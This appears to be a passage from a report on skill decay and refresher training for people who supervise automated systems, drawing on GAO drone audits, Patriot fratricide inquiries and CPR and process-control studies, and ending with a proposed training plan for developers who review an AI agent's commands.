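Some of the US Army's Shadow drone units belong to infantry brigades. According to GAO, the Army's 2015 review of drone training concluded that the leaders of these brigades might not be fully aware of what their drone units had to practise. Pilots in seven of GAO's eight discussion groups said that the leaders of the larger, non-aviation units above them did not understand drone training. Four of the six units that answered GAO's questionnaire agreed, and one wrote of "a fundamental lack of understanding of our training requirements".

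An infantry commander has spent years learning to recognise a rifle company that is out of practice, but a drone crew in its ground station may look the same to him whether it has flown ten hours this year or a hundred. He may not realise that sending one pilot to guard a gate can cancel a whole training flight. A warrant officer, a technical specialist who oversees the unit's flying, could presumably tell him, but the Army's reviewers found that a number of these officers were not qualified and current on the aircraft they oversaw.

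Most of this evidence comes from the commanders' subordinates, who had reasons to complain. But officials at Army Forces Command and an official who manages drone soldiers' assignments said the same about infantry commanders, and they had less to gain from saying it. GAO reports what these people thought the commanders knew, which is weaker evidence than a test of the commanders' knowledge.

Air Force drone pilots did almost no continuation training, even though their leaders understood flying and knew about the problem. Drone squadrons belong to wings whose business is flying, and the leaders who knew ranged from squadron commanders to the general in charge of Air Combat Command. Their experience suggests that ignorance is not the main reason leaders fail to protect training.

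The Army's problem also persisted after its top leaders learned of it. Its Chief of Staff had ordered the 2015 review, which ended that March. GAO reported in 2017 that 61 of 73 drone units flew less than half of the 340-hour annual minimum in the fiscal year that ended in September 2015. Half of that year had passed before the review ended, so it was early to expect an improvement. But GAO also recommended that the Army revise its strategy to address poor facilities, scarce airspace and units' inability to fly more than one drone at a time, and it still listed that recommendation as open in July 2024.

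GAO also recommended that the Army ask pilots in drone units what was getting in the way of their training. In 2018 and 2019, Army officials replied that they already had several ways of gathering feedback. In 2020, they said that the Army surveyed drone school graduates about five months after graduation, inspected units and held regular meetings on drone problems. GAO accepted this explanation. A survey at five months may show whether the school taught pilots what they needed, but it comes too early to identify someone like the pilot who flew 36 training hours in three years.

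Leaders' ignorance probably made the Army's problem worse, since a leader who doesn't know what a training flight involves will give it up more readily. But the Air Force had a similar gap under leaders who knew what training flights involved.

### Patriot and the belief that automation replaces expertise

A leader may know a system fairly well and still think its automation makes training less important. The best-documented example is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

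John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reviews the Army's attempts to fit the system to its users through its MANPRINT programme. Patriot's developers had wrongly assumed that automation would remove many of the human errors seen in older systems and reduce the need for training.

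When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use automatic mode. But an incoming ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to direct every step of the response, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls that the Army came out of that war overconfident about Patriot. It then reduced its operating crews' experience and training. He doesn't prove that overconfidence caused these cuts. The Army was also shrinking in the 1990s, and money may have been a factor.

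People who supervise an automated system may have to learn two ways of working, with the automation and without it, as Hawley and colleagues explained in their 2005 primer on air defence. The new system also tends to be more complicated than the old one. Leaders can still believe that automation reduces the need for training, because supervisors often have less to do from moment to moment. Hawley had written the first version of the primer in 1992 and had urged the people developing Patriot and its training to be cautious about automatic mode, but he did not persuade them.

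During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units successfully engaged ballistic missiles in nine of their 11 engagements. In the other two, they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed crews to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and this crew had less than ten seconds to decide.

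After that accident, units began keeping their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted to check a target again before firing. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director, a battalion-level officer, ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare for a possible shot. But the units below him were in automatic mode, so a launcher could fire as soon as it was ready, and one did. With no ballistic missile to intercept, its missile homed in on the F/A-18.

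The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and considered the system too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Crews practised set routines until they could do them well, and evaluators then tested them on the same routines. The crews passed, so their commanders thought they were ready for combat. Those results would have given a commander who already trusted the machine no reason to doubt it.

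Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected, but the crews' training did not cover this. Hawley found that people assessing the system tended to dismiss human errors as isolated training problems that schools or units could fix later, and that mostly nobody fixed them. This must have been convenient for the developers, who could carry on with the system, but it left units responsible for a problem they might not have known about.

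The time that the Army allowed for preparing Patriot crews also suggests that it underestimated the job. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, compared the time people needed to qualify for three similar jobs:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted crew member | About 9 months |
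| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller (en route) | 28 to 40 months |

More than half of the American enlisted soldiers' classroom course covered maintenance rather than fighting an air battle. The American figures are estimates from conversations with specialists, and the Israeli figure includes time serving in a unit. The comparison doesn't show that Israeli crews make fewer mistakes, and Hawley and colleagues did not claim that 31 months was the right length. But people who saw a Patriot crew member's job as similar to an air traffic controller's would probably not have chosen eight months.

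Hawley had a personal stake in the matter, since he had warned the Army and it had ignored him. But the board of inquiry criticised the same kind of training, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also called for better training and more crew control over firing decisions. There is good evidence that the Army trusted Patriot too much and trained its crews too little.

Correcting leaders' beliefs about automation may not be enough. After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training had still not become substantially longer and that crews moved on before they became truly proficient. The Army's ordinary personnel rules kept moving them regardless of what its leaders believed about automation.

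### More requirements than time

Suppose our drone pilot's squadron has 240 working days in a year, and its headquarters have given it 280 days' worth of missions, drills, courses and inspections (the numbers are invented). Each headquarters sees only its own demands, which are reasonable. The squadron's leader can ask to drop some of the work, admit that 40 days' worth did not get done, or report more work than the squadron did.

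Hawley quotes a 2006 briefing in which the Army's test command told the Army's second most senior officer that it saw no indication units could find the time, resources or people to train adequately on a new set of digital command systems. Even a leader who understood those systems and believed in training could be unable to provide it.

The drone audits show less sign of false reporting. The commander at Creech excused three units from training for four of their seven missions, and many of the Army and Air Force units that GAO studied admitted their shortfalls. If pilots at Creech had routinely claimed training they hadn't done, their completion rate for air interdiction would probably have been much higher than 26%. Pressure to claim compliance may well exist in other units, but these audits are not good evidence for it.

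Leaders can overlook the gap when they treat an accurate figure they helped produce as independent evidence. GAO recommended that the Army check whether its entrance test predicted who would become a good drone pilot. The Department of Defense replied that 98% of soldiers graduated from the drone school, which it took as a sign that the existing methods were good enough. But Army officials had told GAO that senior leaders pressed the school to get candidates through. The 98% may reflect good candidates, good teaching or that pressure, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

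Something similar happened when a Patriot unit prepared to test new software in 2005 and 2006. Hawley's team watched the unit complete its training events while individuals and crews failed to meet their performance objectives. A leader could easily have taken an accurate report that the unit had completed its events to mean that the crews were ready. During the test, the crews too often shot down simulated friendly aircraft in conditions like those of 2003. According to Hawley, the request to release the software still contained the usual assurances that all was well and mostly left out the problems with training and human performance.

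A vague requirement makes the gap easier to overlook. American rules have long required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot, but Hawley says nobody has clearly defined it. Officials can therefore claim to meet the requirement by having someone sit at the console, whether or not that person could recognise a bad decision. He argues an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. A company that has a developer approve an AI agent's commands could make the same mistake if it checked only that someone had clicked "approve".

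### Waivers that become routine

Waivers are a more open way to handle a requirement that people cannot meet. A leader lets someone do a job without one of the usual qualifications, and there is a record of the decision. But a sensible exception can gradually become the normal way to fill a post.

The US Army's drone instructor course had four main entry requirements: a minimum rank, the highest readiness level, enough flying hours and a recent flight. When experienced pilots were scarce, the commander of a candidate's battalion and the commander of the drone school could agree to waive a requirement. GAO counted how often this happened:

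| Period | Pilots attending | With a waiver | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2013 | 98 | 37 | 38% |
| Fiscal year 2014 | 62 | 30 | 48% |
| October 2014 to February 2015 | 26 | 6 | 23% |
| Total | 186 | 73 | 39% |

The Army granted fewer waivers in 2014 than in 2013, but the share of pilots with one rose because the number who met every requirement fell from 61 to 32. When almost half the people on a course have a waiver, a leader can learn little from its entry requirements about who is teaching the next group of pilots.

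Each of these decisions may have been reasonable. A unit without an instructor can hardly train, and an inexperienced instructor is probably better than none. Officials at the Army's aviation centre told GAO they would have preferred to grant no waivers. The Army gave remedial training to candidates who had not reached the required readiness level or had not flown recently. In fiscal year 2015 it stopped waiving those two requirements, which probably helps explain the lower share that year.

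However, it could still waive the requirements for rank and flying hours, and it did not plan to give inexperienced instructors extra preparation. It also expected the shortage of experienced pilots to last another four years, through fiscal year 2019, which made the waivers close to standard policy.

The figures show that waivers had become common, but not how much harm they did. GAO did not find out whether instructors with waivers taught any worse, and the totals combine very different cases. A corporal with 500 flying hours would need a waiver for rank, and a sergeant with 50 would need one for hours, but the sergeant's inexperience is surely a bigger concern.

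The Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar problem, but it left less of a record. Hawley found that the Army's usual assignment practices tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at battery and battalion level. No one needed a waiver to do this, so leaders had nothing to count. The drone instructors' waivers at least let auditors see what was happening, and the Army began to tighten its rules.

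### The case for training just before deployment

Low training hours at home could be the result of a sensible plan. Because skills decay, a crew may have lost much of what it practised a year before deployment by the time it leaves. If aircraft, money and airspace are scarce, a leader might reasonably give them to the units about to deploy and let the others do guard duty. All 13 deployed Shadow units in the Army's 2015 review received one of the top two training grades, which seems to support this approach.

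Those grades don't show that the crews were ready when they arrived. The Army based them on hours flown over a year, and many of those hours may have come after the units deployed. A crew could arrive badly out of practice, learn on real missions and still finish the year with the top grade. The soldiers relying on its pictures in the first few weeks would have been at risk. A leader would need test results from just before departure to defend late training.

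Late training also needs enough room in the schedule. Suppose a Shadow unit has flown 150 hours and wants to reach 340 in the eight weeks before it deploys. It must fly the remaining 190 hours at a rate of almost 24 a week. If it can fly only one drone at a time, as GAO found in some units, it must fly for nearly five hours every weekday. The unit could manage this with good weather and free airspace. If it could use the airspace on only two days a week, it would have to fly for almost 12 hours on each. The plan would be impossible if the unit had to deploy earlier, and might be impossible if several neighbouring units needed the same instructors.

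The plan works best for people who have already learned the job, because they relearn lost skills quickly. A pilot who qualified and then spent three years mostly on other duties may never have become proficient with a crew. Eight weeks may be enough for a refresher but far too little to teach that pilot what the unit should have taught over those three years.

Leaders who deliberately postpone training ought to know which pilots still need it, and someone also has to check that the training later takes place. Forces Command sometimes didn't know that pilots were undertrained until after it had declared their units available, though those pilots may have caught up before they left.

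Many supervisors have no quiet period before a deployment. Air Force drone pilots at Creech flew real missions from their home base. A power-station operator or a developer who reviews an AI agent's commands may have to deal with a failure on any working day. Concentrating training before a deployment can make sense for an Army unit with a firm departure date, but the leaders of these other supervisors have no such reason to postpone training.

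### How far poor training caused the accidents

According to GAO's 2017 audit, the Army found a higher accident rate in its drone units than in its other aircraft, and Army officials said that training shortfalls had contributed. That was an informed judgment, not a measurement. Besides crew training, drones and crewed aircraft differ in how they are built and how much risk commanders will take with them, among other things. A better test would compare units that flew the same drone in similar conditions after different amounts of training.

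The grades make the officials' explanation harder to assess. The accidents that prompted the Army's 2015 review happened in combat, yet the deployed units were the ones with high training grades. Flight hours may have been a poor measure of skill, or crews may have had their accidents early in a deployment, before they had much practice. Training may also have mattered less than the officials thought. GAO's figures do not show which of these explanations is correct.

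The evidence is stronger for Patriot, because investigators examined two accidents in detail. Even so, both began when the machine misidentified something. Hawley also blames the way the Army organised command and chose its crews. He thinks the people at the consoles largely did what the Army had taught them, and that the causes went back to decisions made years earlier.

Better training could plausibly have saved the F/A-18. The tactical director either did not know that the units below him were in automatic mode or forgot what would happen when their launchers became ready. Practice in ordering launchers to be made ready and seeing the effect might have prevented the mistake. The board of inquiry recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. Blaming one officer may also make it easier for leaders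 to overlook how they trained him.

The Tornado is a harder case. In less than ten seconds, the Patriot crew would have had to doubt a classification that the Army had taught them to trust, find a reason to reject it and decide not to fire. A better-trained crew would have known that such errors happened and might have hesitated. But Hawley has come to think that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, more training would have improved the crew's chances of avoiding the mistake, but those chances would still not have been good.

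## What refresher training should contain and how often it is needed

A leader who finds time for refresher training still has to decide how often to hold it and what people should practise, and these decisions need different evidence. Our drone pilot could practise radio calls every week and still lose her ability to handle an engine failure. If she instead took an excellent engine-failure course every three years, she would be unprepared for most of the time in between.

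### How to set an interval

Refresher sessions should be frequent enough that a supervisor's skill never falls below the minimum the job requires. The leader therefore sets that minimum first, based on the skill needed to handle a failure and not on what trainees usually score. If a drone with a dead engine can be recovered for only 90 seconds, a pilot who needs two minutes to complete the drill will lose it, even if she was the fastest in her class. For a developer who reviews an AI agent's commands, the minimum might be a detection rate. If the agent proposes ten destructive commands a year and her company can survive only one, she has to catch at least 90% of them.

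Suppose the squadron requires our pilot to score at least 70 out of 100 on her first attempt at an engine failure. She scored 80 at the end of training, so she can lose 10 points, which was one standard deviation in her class, and still meet the requirement.

The next step is to estimate how fast she will lose them. On Tatel's average line for accuracy, the loss is 0.25 standard deviations plus 0.08 a month, so she would reach the minimum after

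(1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.08 = 9.4 months

But booking the refresher for month nine would be rash, because skills decay at very different rates. If her skill's loss were one standard deviation (0.65) worse than the average, she would reach the minimum in about five weeks. A squadron with no data of its own might start with a three-month interval. By then even the fast-decaying skill would be only a point or two below the minimum, and the average one would be well above it. The schedule should also leave some slack, since other work will sometimes delay a session.

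A first-look test at the start of each session shows whether the guess was right. If our pilot scores 66, she has probably been below the minimum for some time, and the squadron might halve the next gap. If she scores 77, the squadron could lengthen the gap, but one good result may be luck. It is sensible to shorten the gap after a single bad score and lengthen it only after two or three good ones, because wasting an afternoon on an early session is much less serious than risking an aircraft by holding the session too late.

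### What resuscitation trials show about frequency

Some of the best evidence on how often refresher training is needed comes from cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Many health workers seldom perform CPR, and training manikins can score their technique automatically.

Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, tested which training interval gives the best CPR after a year. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2022) summarise the trial in *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*. It randomly assigned 167 nurses to practise on a manikin for two minutes every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months, with on-screen feedback and spoken coaching. Those who practised monthly had significantly better skills than the other groups.

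These nurses also practised most, so the trial doesn't separate the benefit of frequent sessions from that of more total practice. This hardly matters to a leader choosing a schedule, because the significant improvement took only twelve two-minute sessions a year, 24 minutes in total.

Results from other studies are less consistent. In *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025) found no difference between training every three months and every six, and suggested that six may be enough. But both groups averaged about 95% overall, which left little room for a difference. On compression depth, which people found harder, the averages were 83% and 75%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

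*What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in CPR for children, found no agreement on the best interval. Studies with monthly or more frequent sessions reported improvements, while those with less frequent sessions had mixed results. According to the review, frequent sessions can also lead to high dropout and cost more. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, another review, found that people retained more from repeated sessions than from a single course. However, several of its studies had a moderate to high risk of bias, and many followed people only briefly.

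CPR is a brief physical routine, and the rescuer usually does not have to work out which of several hidden faults has stopped the patient's heart. Two minutes might be enough for our pilot to rehearse the controls she would move after an engine failure, but not to work through a set of contradictory readings. The trials are a good reason to prefer short, frequent sessions for a drill, but they do not show how often diagnosis should be practised.

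### Predicting when one person needs a refresher

A fixed interval is too long for people who forget quickly and needlessly short for others. The Predictive Performance Equation, developed at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tries to forecast each person's decline from the dates and scores of their earlier sessions. Gluck, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Performance in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, set out its two main steps:

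activation = (N + a)^0.1 × T^(−d)

performance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((threshold − activation) ÷ s))

Activation stands for how easily the person can call up the skill. It rises with N, the number of practice sessions so far, and a gives credit for experience from before the records began. It falls as T grows. T is the average age of the sessions, weighted so that recent ones count more (each session's weight is proportional to its age to the power −0.6). The decay rate, d, determines how steeply activation falls:

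d = b + m × the average of 1 ÷ log(gap between sessions)

Longer gaps make d smaller, so people who spread out their practice forget more slowly. The second step converts activation into a score between 0 and 1, and s sets how sharply the score changes around the threshold. A computer finds the values of a, b, m and the threshold that best fit the person's past scores. When the person has only a few scores, it relies on values from an earlier group of trainees.

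Suppose two pilots each do four practice sessions, one every 7 days and the other every 30. With invented values (a = 0, b = 0.05, m = 0.2, threshold = 0.5 and s = 0.1, with time in days and natural logarithms), both would score about 98% the day after their last session. Ninety days later, the first would score 66% and the second 85%. If the pass mark were 75%, the first pilot would already be overdue for a refresher, while the second could wait.

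Gluck and colleagues tested the equation on young adults with German driving licences, which require first-aid training that includes CPR. Thirty-five people completed three sessions over several months. Only two reached the 75% pass mark on the initial test. The equation had predicted much better scores because its starting values came from a more proficient group, but its errors shrank as the researchers added more of each person's results. Before testing everyone again a year later, the researchers published a forecast of each person's score, so they could not adjust the equation to fit the results.

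They also tried adding the date of each person's licence, assuming that everyone had reached the pass mark at the time, but this made the predictions worse. A record of past course completion is apparently of little use for prediction, even in a model designed to use it.

Gluck, Jastrzembski and Krusmark, who helped to develop the equation, say it has worked on tasks ranging from simple memory exercises to medical skills. Fault diagnosis is a different sort of task, so a squadron would need to check the forecasts against its own first-look scores before relying on them.

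Oermann and colleagues tested whether a scheduling tool based on the same research keeps people proficient. They recruited 475 nursing students at ten American schools, who did four CPR sessions spaced 1, 7, 30 or 90 days apart. For the next year, the students had refreshers every three months, every six months, or whenever the tool predicted that their compression score would fall to 75. Every session began with a first-look test of about two minutes of CPR without feedback.

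After a year, students on the three-month and personalised schedules scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on compressions than those on the six-month schedule. Average scores did not differ significantly between the three-month and personalised groups, but scores varied less in the personalised group, which is useful to a leader worried about the weakest member of the crew.

A much simpler rule might have done nearly as well. The tool mostly scheduled the first refresher near the shortest or longest gap it was allowed, 7 days or six months. A leader could imitate this without equations by bringing people back after a week if they were not safely above the pass mark, and after six months if they were. The trial did not test that rule. *A novel retraining strategy of chest compression skills for infant CPR* (Gugelmin-Almeida, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported high retention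 among 118 healthcare students when each person's retraining was based on tested competence, but the study was observational.

Only 225 of the students in Oermann's study completed the year, mainly because others graduated and moved away. The manikin's manufacturer funded the study, and some of the researchers came from the laboratory that developed the tool, so an independent trial would be useful.

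The trial is also relevant to training new supervisors. Students whose first four sessions were a day or a week apart scored higher at the end of initial training, but their scores fell significantly over the next three to six months. Students whose sessions were 30 or 90 days apart scored lower at the end of initial training, but their scores held steady. Oermann and colleagues suggest starting with sessions a few days apart and then lengthening the gaps.

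### Doing the task or going over it on paper

Frequent refresher training will matter little if the sessions preserve the wrong knowledge or skills. Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting skill decay*, compared four kinds of refresher in two experiments with 68 people each. Participants learned to start up a simulated wastewater plant, which took 11 steps in a fixed order. A week later, two groups in each experiment had a 20-minute refresher and a control group had none. Each group had about 22 people (Kluge, 2016, *Cognitive Readiness*). Everyone was tested again a week after the refresher.

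| Experiment | Refresher | What people did | What it preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practice | Repeated the start-up | Skill |
| 1 | Skill demonstration | Performed the start-up as a test | Skill, but with a higher mental workload |
| 2 | Symbolic rehearsal | Went over the steps without performing them | Knowledge, while skill decayed moderately |
| 2 | Procedural knowledge test | Recalled the steps in a test | Knowledge, while skill decayed moderately |

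If the same is true of drone crews, our pilot could study her engine-failure checklist every month and recite it perfectly, yet still perform the drill badly. A quiz would not reveal the problem, because it would test her knowledge of the checklist, which studying preserves.

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, followed this up with 240 engineering students and three versions of the start-up. One had a fixed order, another had final steps that depended on temperature readings, and the third required students to run two procedures at once. The table shows the share of possible mistakes that students made on their first attempt in the final week.

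| Start-up | Practice | Skill test | Symbolic rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Depends on readings | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

With the three versions combined, refreshers reduced mistakes, and practice reduced them more than a skill test did. Rehearsal and skill testing were about equal on mistakes, but the amount the plant produced differed. In the version that depended on readings, students who had only rehearsed purified an average of 0.6 litres of gas, compared with 160 litres after a skill test and 106 after practice. The rehearsal group had averaged 351 litres on their best attempts before the gap. This version is closest to a supervisor's work because people had to interpret the plant's state before choosing what to do.

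The comparison between practice and testing is not quite fair, because the practice group did the start-up four times with the manual beside them, while the test group had one attempt and no manual. The practice group may have done better simply because it had more repetitions. Frank and Kluge still suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile option because it can take less time. A session can also combine the two by opening with an unaided attempt and continuing with coached practice, as Oermann's did.

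All these participants were novices, and the gaps lasted weeks. Experienced supervisors will probably lose less skill in two weeks, but their gaps may last many months. The experiments are better evidence about which kind of refresher to choose than about how long its effect will last.

Routine work is a poor substitute for these refreshers. In another experiment Kluge describes, people ran the same simulated plant once a week during the gap, but their tasks did not require starting it up. She concludes that normal operations alone do not keep people ready for rare ones.

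For a rare procedure with fixed steps, an on-screen guide might replace some of the training. Kluge's team built one that directs the operator's eyes to the next control. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* reports that such guides improved performance but did not stop the underlying skill from decaying. A guide could help our pilot through the engine-failure steps, but only after she has realised the engine is failing, and only if the display still works.

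### Practising with the automation off

Kluge recommends choosing what to practise by its difficulty, importance and frequency. She also separates two kinds of unusual situation. Some, such as starting up a plant, are rare but have a written procedure. Others are ambiguous, dangerous and short of time, and people have to solve a problem that no procedure quite fits. Repetition suits the first kind, but the second calls for varied practice because nobody can repeat a situation that has never happened.

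Turning the automation off is one way to practise. In the NASA experiment, airline pilots had kept their hand-flying skills better than their ability to work out where they were and what came next, so hiding the moving map for 20 minutes might be more useful for our pilot than flying by hand. She would estimate her position, fuel and arrival time from the basic readings, then uncover the map to see how far out she was.

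The software equivalent is an unaided task, in which the developer does a job she would normally give to the agent. This gives her practice and shows her how the files and databases fit together, which she needs to know to judge the agent's commands.

### Practising with the automation wrong

When an instructor switches the automation off, everyone knows it, but in a real failure the machine may keep running and present a wrong answer as certain, as Patriot did when it classified a British Tornado as a missile. A briefing on Patriot's mistakes would not have given the crews practice at catching one.

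Refreshers should therefore include automation that fails without warning. The failures need to vary, since practice on a few familiar faults apparently didn't help the pilots in the NASA experiment with other ones. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* describes an experiment in which some teams learned one another's information needs, some learned fixed rules for communicating, and some trained with deliberate disruptions that prevented them from coordinating in their usual way. The teams that trained with disruptions performed best after a period without practice. This only indirectly supports varying the faults in one person's refreshers, because the experiment was on initial training and teamwork.

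Supervisors who see too many failures in training could learn to distrust working automation and take over needlessly, as the Watchkeeper pilot did. Some exercises should look alarming but end well if the supervisor leaves the automation alone, and the instructor should mark an unnecessary takeover as an error.

A leader can also put test cases into real work. Airport X-ray systems can add a picture of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag, then display a notice that it was a test. This gives screeners practice at finding weapons, which they might otherwise rarely see. Their employer also learns how often they find them on an ordinary shift, without a chance to prepare.

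The method suits work in which a person judges one item after another and a false item can do no harm. It would suit the developer's queue of commands but not a drone flight, because a fake engine warning during a real mission might lead the crew to abandon troops who need them or to shut down a working engine.

### Simulators and live work

Some failures are too dangerous to practise outside a simulator. In one, a pilot can crash ten times in an afternoon, and her instructor can repeat the same fault exactly and score every attempt. Live work has the boredom, interruptions and real consequences that a simulator mostly lacks, and it better tests whether she notices a fault when she doesn't expect one.

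Refresher training often doesn't require an expensive replica of the control station. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* concludes that, for retaining complex cognitive skills, physical realism matters less than whether people have to think as they would on the job. For practising diagnosis, a laptop that shows plausible engine readings and makes our pilot choose between two explanations may be better than a full cockpit in which the instructor announces the fault. She still needs realistic controls to practise the physical response.

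*What should I do now?* reports two small field studies in the chemical industry. In one, 24 trainee technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality and afterwards made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people did three short sessions of game-like teamwork training on the job and afterwards used more of the skills. The second study compared people before and after training, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing that researchers were watching. Still, both studies suggest that short refreshers can fit into a working plant.

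Stress is harder to simulate, but it affects monitoring, the part of the job that supervisors do most. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) had 76 engineering students start the simulated wastewater plant two weeks after learning how. Some had just been through a mock job interview and counted backwards in seventeens in front of an unfriendly panel. The stress did not reduce their output, but it made them worse at their secondary task, monitoring a tank. A pilot under pressure might likewise finish the engine-failure checklist but stop watching her altitude. An instructor could practise this with her by playing a commander who keeps demanding updates while she deals with the fault.

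Crews also need some practice together, because a team can lose its coordination even if its members keep their individual skills. Kluge advises training the people who actually work together. However, in one experiment in the scoping review, teams whose membership changed between training and testing did better in some respects than teams that stayed the same. If one regular member is away and a qualified substitute is free, a squadron probably shouldn't cancel the session. The review found no studies of refreshers for whole teams on complex cognitive tasks, so the best interval for crew training is unknown.

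### A yearly plan for someone who reviews an AI agent

This proposed plan is for the developer who approves an AI agent's commands. It draws on the research on nurses, students and pilots, but the hours are initial guesses that should be adjusted using her test results. Suppose she works 230 eight-hour days a year, or 1,840 hours, and reviews 50 requests a day.

| Activity | How often | Hours a year |
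|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors in her normal queue | 4 a month, about 10 minutes each with feedback | 8 |
| Unaided task | Once a month, 2 hours | 24 |
| Failure drill | Every 3 months, 3 hours | 12 |
| Review of recent errors and changes to the agent | Every 3 months, 1 hour | 4 |
| Total | | 48 |

This comes to 2.6% of her working time, during which someone else must cover her queue or the agent must wait.

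A seeded error is a harmful-looking command, such as one to delete the wrong folder or send customer data to an outside address, that the company has disabled and placed among the real requests. The company should base seeded errors on mistakes that agents have made, and change them often enough that the supervisor can't learn to recognise them by their style. As soon as she decides, the system tells her that the command was a test and what was wrong with it. If the company trains the agent on her decisions, it should leave out those she made on seeded errors.

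The reviewer must treat every suspicious command as real. If the agent proposes ten destructive commands a year and the company adds 48 harmless tests, about five in six of the dangerous-looking commands she sees will be tests, and she may become careless with all of them if she works this out. The company should also count how often she refuses safe commands, because a reviewer who refuses everything would have a perfect detection rate.

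The seeded-error results will be too imprecise to rank reviewers who differ by one missed error. If a reviewer catches 11 of 12 seeded errors in a quarter (92%), her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. Even if she catches 43 of 48 over a year, the range is still about 77% to 97%. The company can use these figures to notice a sharp drop in one person's performance or, by pooling several reviewers' results, a gradual decline across the team.

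For the unaided task, she spends 90 minutes working on a copy of the database, doing a job the agent usually does, such as clearing out old test data. In the last half hour, she reads a batch of the agent's past commands without its explanations. She writes down what each would do and whether she would approve it, then compares her answers with what happened.

The failure drill also uses a copy, so the simulation is unusually realistic: the screen and commands can be the same as in her real work. The agent works correctly for a while and then makes a mistake, such as treating live customer records as test data. She has to notice, stop it, find out what it has already changed, repair the damage and restart it with better instructions. An instructor scores this first attempt without helping, then coaches her through two or three different failures. In one drill a year, the agent does something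 that looks alarming but is correct.

The company should set a passing standard in advance, perhaps catching the fault before any records disappear and restoring normal service within 30 minutes. If the supervisor falls short, she repeats the drill with a new fault within a month. After she passes three or four drills in a row on the first attempt, the company could try waiting four months between drills. It should shorten the gap again when it installs a new version of the agent, because she may have learned to recognise mistakes that the new version no longer makes.

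A new reviewer should do the first few drills about a week apart and then move gradually to the normal schedule. Someone who has never done the agent's work by hand will need initial training first.

If the company can spare only 32 hours, it could schedule the unaided task every three months instead of every month. It should cut the seeded errors and the drills last, since they give her practice in noticing and diagnosing failures, which her ordinary work seldom requires.

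## How staffing and schedules can protect training time

A refresher plan works only if someone else covers the supervisor's ordinary work or the work can wait. Leaders can add people, cut the work or schedule fixed training time. The US Army began by telling its drone units to train more.

### Orders without airspace

After its March 2015 review, the Army adopted a strategy to increase flight training at home, issue guidance on training requirements and report units' training to higher commands. GAO's 2017 audit tracked the results in Shadow units that were not deployed. In fiscal year 2015, 61 of 73 units averaged 129 hours against the goal of 340. In the first three quarters of fiscal year 2016, 68 of 78 units averaged 79 hours.

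The second figure covers only nine months. At the same pace, those units would have flown about 105 hours by the end of the year, still fewer than 129. Most units had averaged 150 in fiscal year 2014, before the review. The groups of units differ from year to year, so the decline may not be real, but the figures show no sign of the increase the Army wanted.

These figures provide little evidence about whether closer reporting helps. The general in charge of Army Forces Command began monthly reviews of units' training hours in May 2016, so his reviews could have affected only the last two of the nine months. But the figures do suggest that orders and guidance achieve little when units lack something they can't get by trying harder. Army officials blamed inadequate facilities, a lack of airspace and the inability to fly more than one drone at a time. If a base gives a Shadow unit two two-hour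 slots a week for a single drone, the unit can fly at most 208 hours a year, and monthly reviews can't raise that limit.

Some units found ways around the limits. One at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State travelled to a training centre at Yakima, where there was more airspace, though travelling takes time and money. Staff at Fort Irwin in California launched drones and passed control to pilots at Fort Hood in Texas. This requires people at another base, and the Texas pilots presumably get no practice at launching.

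GAO reports that in 2020 the Army gave commanders new worksheets for planning flying hours. Commanders can enter their unit's staffing, the condition of its equipment and the months available for training. This should help them see early when a goal is out of reach, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding airspace.

### How many people a squadron needs

When the shortage is of people, a leader can estimate its size:

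people needed = hours of operations, training and other duties ÷ hours one person has

Suppose our drone pilot's squadron has 50 pilots who all work her 50-hour week: 36 hours of missions, 4 of training, 6 of guard duty and cleaning, and 4 of paperwork and medical checks. The squadron wants to double each pilot's training to 8 hours. That adds 200 hours a week, which looks like the work of four more pilots.

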